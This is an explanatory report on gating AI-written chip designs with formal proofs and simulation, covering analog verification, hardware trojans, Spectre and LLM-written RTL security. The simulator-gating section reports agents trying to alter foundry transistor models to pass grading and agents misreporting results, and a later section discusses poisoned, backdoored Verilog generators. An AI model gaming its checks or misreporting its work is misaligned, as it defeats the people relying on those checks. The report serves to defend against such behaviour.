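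The slack test also accepts any value of 0 or more, with no margin. One agent withheld a version that used 1.6 percent less energy because its hold slack was only 0.197 ps and a violation in the final run would have meant a score of zero.

Ganesan had to read the logs to find two errors in the script. At first it read the number of rule violations from the first round of routing instead of the last. Early netlist simulations also produced no outputs, because the simulator had left some signals inside the registers unconnected. Ganesan says that neither error favored any design.

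## Why analog circuits resist formal checking

In a digital circuit, a sagging supply or a long wire delays a signal, but the signal is still a 0 or a 1. Most chips are mixed-signal, meaning they also contain analog circuits, in which the exact voltage is the signal. For example, a radio receiver amplifies a faint voltage from an antenna, and a converter turns a sensor's voltage into a number. Machine-written analog circuits are hard to gate because the equivalence and property checkers described so far cannot take them as input.

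### What an amplifier lacks

Digital proofs rely on signals with two values, time that advances in ticks, and outputs that are either the same or different. A simple amplifier has none of these. Suppose it should multiply its input by 10. A transistor turns a change in input voltage into a change in current, 2 milliamperes per volt, and a 5-kilohm resistor turns the current back into a voltage:

gain = 2 mA/V × 5 kΩ = 10

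An analog circuit's input can be any voltage in its range, so no table can list every case. A logic gate also works with voltages, but it restores a slightly low 1 to the full supply voltage, so small errors disappear at each stage. An amplifier with a gain of 10 multiplies a small input error by 10 along with the signal.

An analog circuit's output also has no next state, because it changes continuously. After the input jumps, the output might close half of the remaining gap to its new value every nanosecond. Less than 1 percent of the original gap is left after seven nanoseconds, but the output never reaches the new value exactly.

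Finally, no two manufactured copies of an amplifier have exactly the same gain. If equivalence requires identical outputs for every input, two copies of the same amplifier are not equivalent. Correctness has to be defined by tolerances, such as a gain between 8 and 12 for an amplifier designed for a gain of 10. According to *CAPER* (2026), the circuit must meet these tolerances over its intended range of inputs and frequencies, despite variation in manufacturing, supply voltage and temperature, and differences between neighboring devices.

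Tolerances also prevent engineers from chaining equivalence proofs as they do for digital circuits. Suppose two amplifiers count as equivalent if their gains differ by at most 0.5. A gain of 9.6 matches 10.0, and 10.0 matches 10.4, but 9.6 and 10.4 don't match. If an agent rewrites an analog block 20 times and each version is compared only with the one before, the last version can differ from the first by much more than the tolerance.

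### Corners and random samples

Engineers check analog circuits mainly with a circuit simulator, which solves the equations for every voltage and current using the factory's models of its transistors. They run it at corners, which are extreme combinations of conditions. Suppose heat lowers the transistor's 2 mA/V to 1.6, cold raises it to 2.4, and manufacturing moves the resistor by up to 10 percent. The gains at the four corners are:

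| | Resistor at 4.5 kΩ | Resistor at 5.5 kΩ |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Cold | 10.8 | 13.2 |

The amplifier has a perfect gain under typical conditions but leaves the 8-to-12 range at two corners.

Corner simulation finds the worst case only if it lies at an extreme of the parameter ranges. A gain that peaks at 60 °C can pass at −40 and 125 °C and still fail in between. Steinhorst warns in a dissertation on analog verification that simulation runs may never reach the behavior that violates the specification.

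Corners usually move all transistors together, but neighboring transistors on one chip also differ slightly, an effect called mismatch. A comparator, a circuit that detects which of two voltages is higher, relies on two matched transistors, and any difference between them shifts its decision threshold. Engineers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly simulates the circuit with random differences drawn from the factory's statistics.

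The number of samples needed for a strong claim is large. If each sample fails with probability p, then n samples all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below one in a million, this probability must be at most 5 percent at p = 10⁻⁶:

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 million

To support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, all 3 million samples must pass. If one fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. At 10 seconds per simulation, 3 million samples take almost a year on one processor, or a little over eight hours on a thousand, and engineers would have to repeat the run after every change to the circuit. A thousand passing samples support a claimed failure rate of only about one in 330. Even one in a million is a modest target for a circuit that a chip uses many times. If a chip has 1,000 comparators that each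 fail at that rate, about one chip in 1,000 has a faulty one.

Engineers can reduce the work by assuming that the threshold follows a bell curve. They estimate its spread from 1,000 samples and check that the tolerance is 4.9 standard deviations from the mean, which corresponds to one failure in a million. But if the true spread is 5 percent larger than the estimate, the failure rate roughly triples. The samples also provide almost no evidence of whether the bell curve holds that far out.

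*Statistical Model Checking* (2010) describes a more careful use of sampling, a sequential test that checks after each run whether there is enough evidence to stop. Its example is a delta-sigma modulator, a circuit that converts analog signals to digital ones. The sampling approach could handle properties beyond the formal methods of the time, including properties of the signal's frequencies, but its answers still have a chance of being wrong.

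### Simplified models of analog blocks

Simulating every transistor is far too slow for a whole chip, so engineers replace each analog block with a simplified model that a digital simulator can run. An amplifier's model might be one line that multiplies its input by 10. A property checker could use a similar model, but its proof would then assume a gain of 10 and would not cover an amplifier whose gain is 7.2.

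Chang and Kundert, in *Specification Driven Analog and Mixed-Signal Verification*, recommend regression tests that automatically compare each model with the transistor circuit. Passing these tests shows that the two match in simulation, but doesn't prove that the model is faithful to the circuit. The tests are still more informative than they would be for a digital block, because most analog outputs change smoothly with their inputs. A match at two nearby voltages is therefore good evidence about the voltages between them. In a digital circuit, one input in billions can produce an output that doesn't fit the pattern of its neighbors.

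### Proofs about small analog circuits

Researchers have worked on formal analog verification for decades, but Steinhorst wrote that it had not yet entered industrial design flows. *Formal Verification of Full-Wave Rectifier* (2009) attributes the slow progress mainly to the mathematics, because analog circuits involve continuous variables and differential equations instead of the finite list of states that digital tools rely on. Ten years later, *Review of Methodologies for Pre- and Post-Silicon Analog Verification in Mixed-Signal SOCs*, by Gielen, Xama and colleagues, still described analog blocks as lacking digital blocks' potential for formal description.

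The main approach is reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of voltages instead of one. Suppose the amplifier's output starts anywhere between 0 and 0.2 V, moves toward 1 V, and closes between 40 and 60 percent of the remaining gap every nanosecond, depending on manufacturing variation. After one nanosecond it must lie between 0.40 and 0.68 V, and after two between 0.64 and 0.87 V. After ten, the gap is at most 0.6¹⁰ V, or about 0.006 V. This calculation covers every starting voltage and every allowed speed, which no finite number of simulations could do.

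When a circuit has several voltages and currents, the exact set of states it can reach has a complicated shape, so tools enclose it in a simpler, larger one. The extra states can cause false alarms but not false proofs. *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification of Hardware* shows the method working on a tunnel-diode oscillator, a very small circuit, but reports that the enclosures can become too loose to prove anything about more complex circuits. Searching both forward from the starting states and backward from the bad states helps.

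The most impressive result concerns a phase-locked loop, which makes a fast clock from a slow one. A comparison circuit repeatedly adjusts an oscillator's control voltages until the oscillator stays in step with the slow clock, a condition called lock. In *Formal Verification of Phase-Locked Loops Using Reachability Analysis and Continuization*, Althoff, Rajhans and colleagues analyzed a 27 GHz loop designed in a 32-nanometer technology, using a model whose variables are three voltages and two phases. The loop is hard to analyze because it switches its charge pumps, which adjust the voltages, thousands of times before it locks. They replaced each exact switching time with a range of possible times, which let them treat the whole cycle as one linear step with uncertain parameters.

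They proved that the model always locks to within 0.1 degrees in at most 2,039 reference cycles, or about 76 microseconds. To prove that it stays locked, they drew a box around the reachable states and showed that all states starting in the box are back inside it some cycles later, without leaving the locked range in between. The box serves the same purpose as the inductive invariant for the two counters earlier. The computation took less than a minute for each of five ranges of starting phase.

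For the worst starting range, the proof guarantees that the loop enters the box within 1,845 cycles, while the slowest of 30 random simulations took 1,271. The bound may be loose, or the simulations may have missed a slow start. The proof covers only a narrow range of starting voltages, which a startup circuit is supposed to set. The model also omits the limits of the charge pumps, so its voltages climb as high as 10 V, far more than such a chip could produce. The model's parameter ranges should be wide enough to include everything the real circuit does, but Althoff and colleagues describe the available methods for checking this as only semi-formal.

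Another group of methods divides the range of each variable into small steps and applies digital model checking to the resulting cells. With 100 steps per variable, four variables give 100 million cells and five give 10 billion. Althoff and colleagues put the limit of these methods at about four variables.

Real circuits have many more, so Abu-Haeyeh and Hedrich, in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Analog Circuits using State Space-Based Model Order Reduction*, automatically shrink the equations of a transistor circuit before the proof. The error below is the average relative difference between the reduced model's frequency response and the original's.

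| Circuit | Transistors | Variables before | Variables after | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | 2 | 38 | 2 | 0.9% |
| Low-pass filter | 11 | 24 | 2 | Under 0.001% |
| Voltage reference | 43 | 90 | 3 | 20% |
| Buffer, with wiring effects | 97 | 882 | 4 | 65% |

Abu-Haeyeh and Hedrich then proved that the filter's output never falls below −2 V for a range of input steps. The filter's reduced model is almost exact, so the proof is strong evidence about the circuit, even though the reduction isn't proved. A similar proof about the 97-transistor buffer would tell us little about the circuit, because its reduced model has an error of 65 percent.

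Equivalence checking for analog circuits usually means finding the largest difference between two versions and comparing it with a tolerance. For linear filters, Abraham (2020), in *Verifying Analog/Mixed-Signal Systems*, describes converting both the specification and the implementation into digital circuits with a fixed word size, which an ordinary checker can then compare. The proof is exact for the digital versions, but the conversion is an approximation. *Improving Verification Coverage of Analog Circuit Blocks by State Space-Guided Transient Simulation* (2010) uses the ordinary simulator, with inputs generated to drive the circuit through all the cells of a divided state space. This compares a netlist with its simplified model much more systematically, but it is still limited in the number of variables it can handle.

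### Analog circuits from AI agents

Language models are already good at analog design when a simulator judges the result. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) has 50 transistor-level tasks from 17 chip designers, all of which end before layout. Agents could use a simulator for two hours, and their circuits then had to pass every one of between 11 and 2,083 hidden electrical checks run by a separate program. The 15 agent configurations passed between 8 and 78 percent of the time, with Claude Fable 5 the best. Nearly all the failures were legal circuits that missed an electrical target. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 48 of the 50 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 18 in all three.

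Many analog designs go wrong in layout. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026) reports this problem with three Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents designing an 11-bit converter in SkyWater's 130-nanometer technology. The converter finds its output bit by bit, comparing the input with voltages from a bank of capacitors. The target was a signal at least 60 decibels stronger than the noise and distortion. All three agents met it in the schematic, but their first layouts lost between 8 and 13 decibels. One layout passed the design-rule and schematic checks even though wires to the capacitors added between 0.36 and 0.67 femtofarads per unit, which distorted the weights of the bits. The agent found the cause by removing one unwanted effect at a time, then rearranged the capacitors. It predicted 63.9 decibels for the new layout and got 63.6.

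That agent had a sanitized older design to work from and finished in 18.9 hours without human help. An agent with only the specification never finished. At the corner with slow transistors, its converter needed 134.5 nanoseconds per conversion but had only 97.7. A stronger model fixed the timing by using smaller capacitors, but this made the wiring errors matter more, and the result under typical conditions was 59.9 decibels.

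Yoshioka judged the designs by simulation at three corners, without noise or mismatch, and did not manufacture any of them. Leaving out mismatch is a large gap for a converter that depends on matched capacitors and transistors.

A few AI-made analog parts have been through a factory:

- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent*, had an agent generate the ring of 48 connection pads around a 28-nanometer mixed-signal chip. Measurements confirmed that the chip worked. Two people had designed the analog core, and the ring is mostly a matter of correct placement and wiring, so this says little about analog performance.
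- Researchers at Princeton manufactured high-frequency radio circuits whose layouts came from AI. These matched or beat layouts by experienced engineers, according to Electronics For You.
- The company Celera is sending customers samples of a chip that it says AI designed, according to eeNews Europe's *Celera samples analog IC designed by AI*. The performance claims are the company's own.

The Princeton circuits are the best evidence of the three, because the AI shaped the part that determines performance and the researchers tested real chips. Measuring a real chip also captures every physical effect that a simulator leaves out, but it is slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues put the price of a manufacturing run at more than $10,000 per square millimeter and the wait at about three months.

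### Gating with a simulator

A company can still reject every analog design that fails simulation. The simulator is deterministic, doesn't require trust in the designer, and can run overnight. According to Tom's Hardware, Synopsys already has an analog agent that works on top of its own simulation and layout tools.

The protection depends heavily on keeping the agent away from the test setup. During development of the benchmark above, some agents tried to alter the temperature coefficients in the factory's transistor models, so the team copied only the submitted circuit into a separate environment for grading. Yoshioka had a supervising agent recompute the results from raw waveforms, which exposed several false passes. One agent had reported 66.99 decibels because its tool had treated capacitance between two signals as capacitance to ground, and a corrected netlist gave 57.67. In another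 case, a helper agent passed by choosing the weights for decoding the output after seeing the test results, which a real chip could not do without calibration.

Even when the simulation is set up honestly, a pass means only that the circuit met its targets under the simulated conditions, to the extent that the foundry's models and the extracted wiring are accurate.

Repeated attempts weaken a sampled check further. Suppose a design has an unacceptable true failure rate of one in 1,000, and the company accepts anything that passes 1,000 random samples. The design passes 37 percent of the time. If an agent submits ten different designs with the same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 99 percent. A sound proof doesn't have this weakness because no wrong circuit can pass it, however many the agent submits. The company can reduce the problem by giving the agent one set of samples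 to work with, testing only its final design on a fresh set, and using far more than 1,000 samples.

The weaker assurance also affects the digital half of a mixed-signal chip. A property checker might prove that the logic reading Yoshioka's converter never picks up an unfinished result, assuming each conversion takes at most 97.7 nanoseconds. The proof would be correct, but only simulation or measurement can support that assumption, and it was false for the converter that took 134.5 nanoseconds at the slow corner.

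## Hardware trojans and information leaks

Unlike the accidental faults described so far, a hardware trojan is deliberate. *Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan* (2017) defines it as a malicious change to a circuit's specification or implementation. A trojan usually has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then takes. The payload might leak an encryption key, corrupt a result or drain a battery.

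The same RTL can be a bug or a trojan depending on the designer's intent, so no tool can tell the two apart from the code. For example, the queue that lost 256 items had a register one bit too small, which was a bug if the designer miscounted and a trojan if the designer did it on purpose.

Intent still matters a great deal for testing. Accidental faults fall more or less anywhere, so ordinary tests find many of them, but an attacker can study the tests and hide a trojan behind a condition they never reach. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that criteria for finding bugs don't carry over directly to trojans. A high mutation score is therefore weak evidence that a design has no trojan, because the faults inserted to measure it imitate mistakes. A proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones, so it works equally well against mistakes and trojans.

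### Where a trojan can enter

| Entry point | Would equivalence checking reveal it? | Would property checking reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification or reference design | No, because the new design faithfully reproduces it | Only if a property covers the changed behavior |
| AI-written RTL | Yes, if a clean reference exists | Only if a property covers it |
| Block bought from another company | Rarely, because the buyer seldom has a clean version | Only if a property covers it |
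| Design tools | Yes, if a trustworthy checker compares the tool's output with its input | Only if engineers also check the netlist |
| Factory | No, because the check ran on files | No, for the same reason |

The first two rows can merge when an agent writes both the C++ model and the RTL. A trojan in the model then passes into the RTL, and the proof is still valid. A company that buys its synthesis tool and its equivalence checker from one vendor relies on that vendor both to synthesize the design and to check the result, which is another reason to want certificates that a separate program can test.

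To find changes made in the factory, engineers have to measure the chips, for example by comparing their power use with that of a chip known to be clean. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) notes that manufacturing variation and measurement noise can hide a small difference, that the measurements rarely show where on the chip the difference comes from, and that a known-clean chip may not exist.

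### What a proof against a clean reference excludes

Suppose an agent rewrites an encryption block to save power, and a sequential equivalence checker returns a full proof that the new RTL matches the old. Then no allowed input sequence after a reset, however rare, can make the two versions' outputs differ.

Equivalence checking does not rule out leaks in behavior that the reference leaves open. Where the old RTL has a don't-care, the new design can produce any value and still pass, including one that depends on a secret key. The same is true for inputs that the engineers excluded by assumption.

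Equivalence checking can also miss trojans in states that the circuit never normally reaches. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (Dai and Yavuz, 2021) describes an audio compression circuit whose three-bit state register normally holds only the values 0 to 5. An attacker who physically disturbs the chip might force the register to 6 or 7. A sequential equivalence proof that starts from reset does not compare the designs in those states, but a combinational check does if the two designs' registers correspond and the reference defines what the circuit does from those states.

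Synthesis tools can also add transitions out of unreachable states, so Dai and Yavuz search the netlist as well as the RTL. Their tool uses KLEE to list the reachable states, finds transitions that lead into them from unreachable ones, and then looks for new behavior after such a transition. It needs no reference and raised no false alarms on their test designs, but an engineer must choose a cycle limit high enough for the tool to find every reachable state.

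Trojans that act through physical effects are another limit of formal checking. In *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested 28 infected encryption circuits from the public Trust-Hub collection. In 15, the payload leaks data through power consumption or leakage current, and in another four it drains the battery. A comparison of digital outputs would probably pass all 19. A combinational checker should at least report any extra registers as unpaired, and someone would then have to ask what they are for.

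The proof also doesn't cover changes made after the check. Rerunning the check on the final netlist covers late edits by people or agents, but not changes made at the factory.

Without a reference design, verification protects only against what the properties cover. Engineers could prove that a queue never overflows and always returns items in order, even though it copies every item to a debug output that no property checks. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) points out that bounded proofs are a further weakness. They are less reliable against trojans than against accidental bugs, because an attacker can deliberately make a trojan activate after the last checked cycle.

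### Following a secret through the circuit

Some properties restrict where information can go, regardless of what the block is supposed to compute. Information-flow tracking gives each signal a one-bit label, which is 1 if a secret could have influenced the signal's value. For example, if `a` is secret and `b` is public, the output of `a AND b` has the label 1 when `b` is 1, but the label 0 when `b` is 0, because the output is then 0 whatever the secret is. A property checker can try to prove that the label on a public output never becomes 1.

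An encryption block has to break this rule because its ciphertext depends on the key. The engineer must therefore exempt the ciphertext from the check, which would then miss a leak hidden in it. Duque Antón and colleagues add that these methods look for particular kinds of payload and miss physical ones, such as changes in power consumption.

Another way to state the same requirement is to compare two runs. Some multipliers finish early if one operand is zero. The code below checks whether that reveals anything about a secret operand:

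```systemverilog
multiplier a (.clk, .rst, .start, .x(number), .y(secret_a), .done(done_a));
multiplier b (.clk, .rst, .start, .x(number), .y(secret_b), .done(done_b));

same_time: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  done_a == done_b);
```

Both copies of the multiplier receive the same public number, and the solver chooses a secret for each. If the public number is 7 and the secrets are 0 and 5, the products are 0 and 35, both correct. But the copy with 0 might finish after one tick and the other after four, which violates the property that both finish together. Someone who times the multiplier can therefore learn whether the secret is zero. A property about a single run would not catch this, because either finishing time is legitimate on its own.

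If the designer wants to keep the shortcut, the specification has to document the leak, and programmers must keep secrets out of the multiplier. The engineer adds an assumption to the harness that either both secrets are zero or neither is. The proof then shows that nothing else about the secret affects the timing.

Ordinary equivalence checking accepts any information leak already present in the reference design. If the reference multiplier leaks through its timing, a cycle-accurate copy leaks too. A transaction check with a flexible delay is weaker because it compares the products and ignores when they arrive, so it could also accept a new timing leak.

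### Finding trojans with two copies of the same design

Duque Antón and colleagues use two copies of the suspect block, so they need neither a reference nor a specification. Both copies get the same inputs, but the solver can start each in any state, so it can start one with the trojan already active and the other with it dormant. The length of the trigger therefore doesn't matter.

The method suits blocks whose result doesn't depend on earlier inputs, as in most encryption accelerators. In a trojan-free block of this kind, new data replaces the old as it moves through the pipeline, so the copies soon agree. The tool finds which registers and outputs the inputs can affect after one clock cycle, after two, and so on, and proves that the copies match for each group. It separately reports any registers or outputs that the inputs never reach. Because the comparison includes registers, it also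 exposes payloads that waste power without changing an output.

The method found the trojan in all 28 circuits, 27 through a failed proof and one through the list of unreached signals. Each proof took between one and three seconds. The clean AES encryption circuits passed. The method raised two false alarms on the RSA circuits after the researchers had removed the trojans by hand, and an engineer had to resolve them.

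The outputs of a queue or processor are supposed to depend on earlier inputs, so two copies in different states would legitimately disagree. Duque Antón and colleagues leave processors to future work and exclude three circuits whose trojans depend only on the current input, since both copies would misbehave in the same way. Still, the check runs in seconds and is close to what gating needs for a bought or AI-written encryption block with no reference design.

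### Searching for logic that rarely does anything

Older methods look for the trojan's trigger. Unused Circuit Identification marks logic that never affected an output during ordinary tests. FANCI estimates how likely each wire is to influence an output, and VeriTrust examines states that the tests didn't cover. Researchers later built trojans that each of these methods missed, according to Duque Antón and colleagues.

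Trojan-free circuits also contain logic that rarely runs, such as error handling, so engineers have to review what a search for such logic finds. Machine-learning classifiers often need no reference design, but *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* warns that a method trained on small benchmarks may not work on large chips. Neither approach can show that a design contains no trojans.

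### Spectre, a leak that the instruction set allows

A design can have serious information leaks even if no attacker helped make it. When a program reaches a branch, a fast processor may need hundreds of clock cycles to fetch the value that decides which way to go, so it guesses and works ahead. If the guess was wrong, it restores its registers and carries on as if the extra work had never happened.

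*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that a processor does not fully undo its work after a wrong prediction. Suppose a program checks that an index lies inside an array before reading the element at that index. An attacker first trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed, then supplies an index outside the array. The processor predicts success, reads a secret byte, and uses it to choose another address to load. It then discards both results, but the loaded data stays in the cache, a small fast memory. By timing later reads, the attacker finds out which address the processor loaded, and from that the byte. The attack worked on processors from Intel, AMD, Samsung and Qualcomm.

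In a Spectre attack, every instruction the processor commits gives the right result, so a check against the instruction set, such as Arm's ISA-Formal, would pass because it compares register values. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) calls these vulnerabilities fundamental design flaws, not processor bugs. The specification was incomplete, and Kocher and colleagues asked for instruction sets to define what a processor may leak.

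Researchers now write such definitions as leakage contracts. Let P be a program, M the public memory, and S and S′ two possible secrets. The contract requires, for all of them:

if O_ISA(P, M, S) = O_ISA(P, M, S′), then O_chip(P, M, S) = O_chip(P, M, S′)

O_ISA is what the program reveals when it runs one instruction at a time, such as its memory addresses and the directions of its branches. O_chip is what an attacker can observe on the real processor, such as the addresses on the memory bus and the clock cycle in which each instruction finishes. The processor must not leak a secret through O_chip that the program doesn't reveal through O_ISA.

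Checking this directly takes four machines, two simple ones for the first equation and two real ones for the second. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) removes the simple ones by reading the same information from the instructions the real processors complete. This relies on the processor being functionally correct. The four-machine version proved none of the paper's secure designs within seven days, while the new method proved all of them, including simple out-of-order processors. The new method also found attacks on BOOM, a larger open-source processor. Tan and colleagues say scaling to more complex processors remains a challenge.

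Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, use the proof assistant Rocq to prove correctness and the absence of timing leaks together. They also show that a processor can leak secrets through choices its specification leaves open. For example, an instruction set may let the processor choose which instruction to interrupt. A processor that interrupts immediately only when a secret bit is 1 follows the specification but leaks the bit. *Granite* therefore requires that such choices depend only on public information, and the same requirement would make sense for don't-cares.

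The processor has a pipeline and branch prediction, and a single theorem covers both it and an encryption program. But the processor supports only a minimal set of instructions, and the proof excludes power consumption. People also had to write the proof, so the method is far from an automatic check that could run every night on an agent's output.

Tools can also derive a leakage contract from an existing design. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) describes a tool that tests a processor with pairs of programs, synthesizes a contract that accounts for the leaks found, and checks the contract up to a bound.

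### Security of AI-written RTL

Language models usually leave out protections that the prompt doesn't ask for. In *All Artificial, Less Intelligence*, Gadde, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had four models write 60,000 SystemVerilog designs from 30 prompts and checked the designs with Cadence's Jasper. At least 60 percent had one of ten known types of weakness. The models, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo and an early LLaMA, are long out of date.

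The 60 percent figure also depends on what counts as a weakness. One prompt asked for two registers, with the second "treated as reserved". A design that let users read the reserved register failed, although the prompt did not say what should happen when a user read it. The properties mainly targeted the weaknesses, so designs that passed could still be functionally wrong.

Two newer studies tested designs by simulation instead of proof, and gave the models specifications that describe only the function.

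| | Chen, Shuai and colleagues (2026), in *HardSecBench* | Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 924, in Verilog and C | 98 designs, each in four hardware languages |
| Models | 18, mostly from 2025 | 5, including GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-v4-Pro |
| Functional tests passed | 74% to 94% | 73% to 79% |
| Security tests passed | 28% to 43% | 14% to 35% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues score each requirement separately and Yang and colleagues score whole designs. Chen's team also used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to build the benchmark, which may have helped that model get the best first-attempt scores on both kinds of test. But the gap between functional and security scores appears for every model in both studies. Feedback on functional errors raised the functional scores in *HardSecBench* to at least 93 percent, while the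 security scores stayed below 47 percent.

A typical omission is a key register that the circuit doesn't clear after use. The ciphertext is correct either way, so functional tests pass. An equivalence check between the RTL and the netlist passes too. A property would catch it:

`done |=> key == 0`

Someone has to know that a property is needed before it can be checked. Yang and colleagues found 283 protective measures listed in the configuration files for the blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. If a model is given only the functional description, its input will probably omit most of them.

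In Yang and colleagues' study, naming the relevant type of weakness in the prompt raised the average security score from 23 to 59 percent but lowered the functional score from 76 to 60. They got better results with a system that writes the functional design first, uses fixed rules to list missing protections, such as clearing a particular register, and then patches the design. Of the designs it produced, 62 percent passed both the functional and security tests. Such a list could be turned into a set of properties with little more work, and proving them would be stronger evidence than the study's simulations.

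### Deliberately corrupted code generators

An attacker can also tamper with a model by planting examples in its training data, so that it writes normal hardware code for most requests and altered code for a few. The literature review *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025) finds that research on defenses lags behind research on attacks. Ordinary benchmarks offer little protection, since they mainly measure functional correctness on requests that the attacker has no reason to target.

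Most existing defenses work on the model. *RTLGuard* (2026) tries to clean a poisoned model after release without making its ordinary Verilog worse, and *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) also defends against backdoors in Verilog generators. A company that has a clean reference doesn't depend on either, because an equivalence check examines the circuit and rejects an altered output, whatever caused the change.

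The agreement method described earlier might help with a new block that has no reference. If one of four models has a backdoor, its altered design will not be equivalent to the other three. The method would fail if the same poisoned public code had reached all four models.

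## Bugs that reach silicon despite formal verification

Most faults that reach silicon are accidents, not trojans. The best known, the Pentium division bug of 1994, made Intel's new processor give slightly wrong answers to a few divisions and did a lot to persuade Intel to prove its arithmetic circuits correct.

### The Pentium's division table

The Pentium divided roughly as people do on paper, one digit of the answer at a time. At each step, the divider looked up the next digit in a table, subtracted that many times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplied what was left by 4. The digits ranged from −2 to 2, so later digits could make up for one that was slightly off, but only by a limited amount:

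2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

After each subtraction, the remainder must be at most 2/3 of the divisor in magnitude. Multiplying it by 4 can raise it to 8/3 of the divisor, and a quotient digit of 2 brings it down to 2/3. Five cells of the table, all near that upper edge, held 0 instead of 2. When a division used one of these cells, the divider subtracted nothing, the remainder stayed near 8/3 of the divisor, and later digits could not correct the answer.

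Only certain divisors could lead to those cells, and they could not do so before the ninth digit, so the wrong answers were nearly right. The best-known example is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, which is 1.33382 but came out as 1.33374 on the Pentium. Intel estimated that one in 9 billion random pairs of numbers would trigger the fault. At that rate, a tester would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

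A proof needs far less work than testing all pairs of numbers, because it only has to check the table's 2,048 cells. It checks that the remainder stays within 2/3 of the divisor, which is an inductive invariant like the one for the two counters earlier. Each of the five faulty cells breaks this rule.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician adding up reciprocals of prime numbers, noticed the errors and made them public in the autumn of 1994. Intel argued that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter one every 27,000 years. IBM estimated one every 24 days for a heavy user and stopped shipping the affected computers. In December, Intel offered a replacement to anyone who asked and took a charge of $475 million.

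Ken Shirriff examined the Pentium under a microscope in 2024 and found 16 cells missing along one edge of the used region in its division lookup table. Divisions could reach only five of them. Intel's corrected version put a 2 in all the unused cells next to that edge, which fixed the table and made it simpler.

### Proof in place of tests at Intel

By the time of the Pentium 4, Intel had a formal verification team working on the floating-point units and other parts of the processor. In *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (2001), Intel's Bob Bentley reported that the team found more than 100 of the nearly 8,000 logic bugs the project found before tape-out. He believed the other checks before manufacture would have missed about 20 of them. In one of these, an adder signalled a nonexistent carry for a particular combination of inputs. Bentley thought a bug like this could have led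 to another recall.

*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola et al., 2009) describes how Intel went further on the Core i7. The company made formal proof the main check for the execution cluster, the part of the core that carries out the arithmetic and logic of every instruction, and dropped coverage-driven simulation of the cluster entirely. The proofs covered the cluster's control logic and stored state as well as its arithmetic, and took about 20 person-years. Intel already had years of experience with such proofs and could spread the cost over a very large number of chips.

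The proofs covered only the cluster. Intel's public list of errata (known faults) for the Core i7 has more than 100 entries, many of them about interrupts, virtual machines, memory accesses and performance counters. Intel describes what software would observe, but usually doesn't say which block was at fault or what had been proved about it, so we can't use the list to calculate an escape rate for the proved part.

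### How often chips work the first time

Chip companies rarely publish their respin histories. The most widely cited figures come from a survey that the Wilson Research Group runs every two years for Siemens, which sells verification tools. A project counts as a first-silicon success if it needs no respin before production. The share of first-silicon successes was around 30 percent for about 20 years, according to Siemens' *Part 12* (2023), and it has fallen in each of the last three editions of the survey.

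| Edition | First-silicon success | Behind schedule | How Siemens describes recruitment now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24% | 66% | Industry lists, including members of Siemens's own training site |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% | A sample provider, with qualifying criteria |
| 2026 | 5% | Most projects | Same as 2024 |

Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against exactly comparing results from before and after the change in recruitment, so the drop from 24 to 14.4 percent may partly reflect who answered the survey. It is also somewhat unclear how respondents were recruited in 2024. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a random sample from purchased industry lists, excluding the company's own customer list to avoid bias, and doesn't mention a sample provider.

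The drop from 14.4 to 5 percent is better supported. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on application-specific and other custom chips and 284 on FPGAs. Five percent of 320 is 16 projects. If nearly all of the 320 answered the question, sampling error would put the true figure between about 3 and 8 percent, well below the 2024 result. But the 2026 sample had an especially large share of CPU, GPU and AI accelerator projects, which are hard to get right. Some of the 2024 questions also had many missing answers, while most of the 2026 questions had 5 percent or fewer missing.

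The answers are self-reported, and nobody checks them against project records. Participants describe the design they consider most important, which may be harder than their average one, and two engineers who worked on the same chip could both report it. Siemens has a commercial interest in the finding that verification is getting harder, although that doesn't make the finding false.

A respin doesn't always mean that verification failed. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, and companies that build leading-edge chips for their own use budget for them. This weakens the fifth premise of the argument for gating, that failed chips are so expensive that companies will insist on the checks anyway. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* says that a 3-nanometer mask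 set, the stencils that print a chip's layers, costs tens of millions of dollars. A company that expects to sell billions of dollars' worth of chips may still prefer an extra round of manufacturing to months of additional checking.

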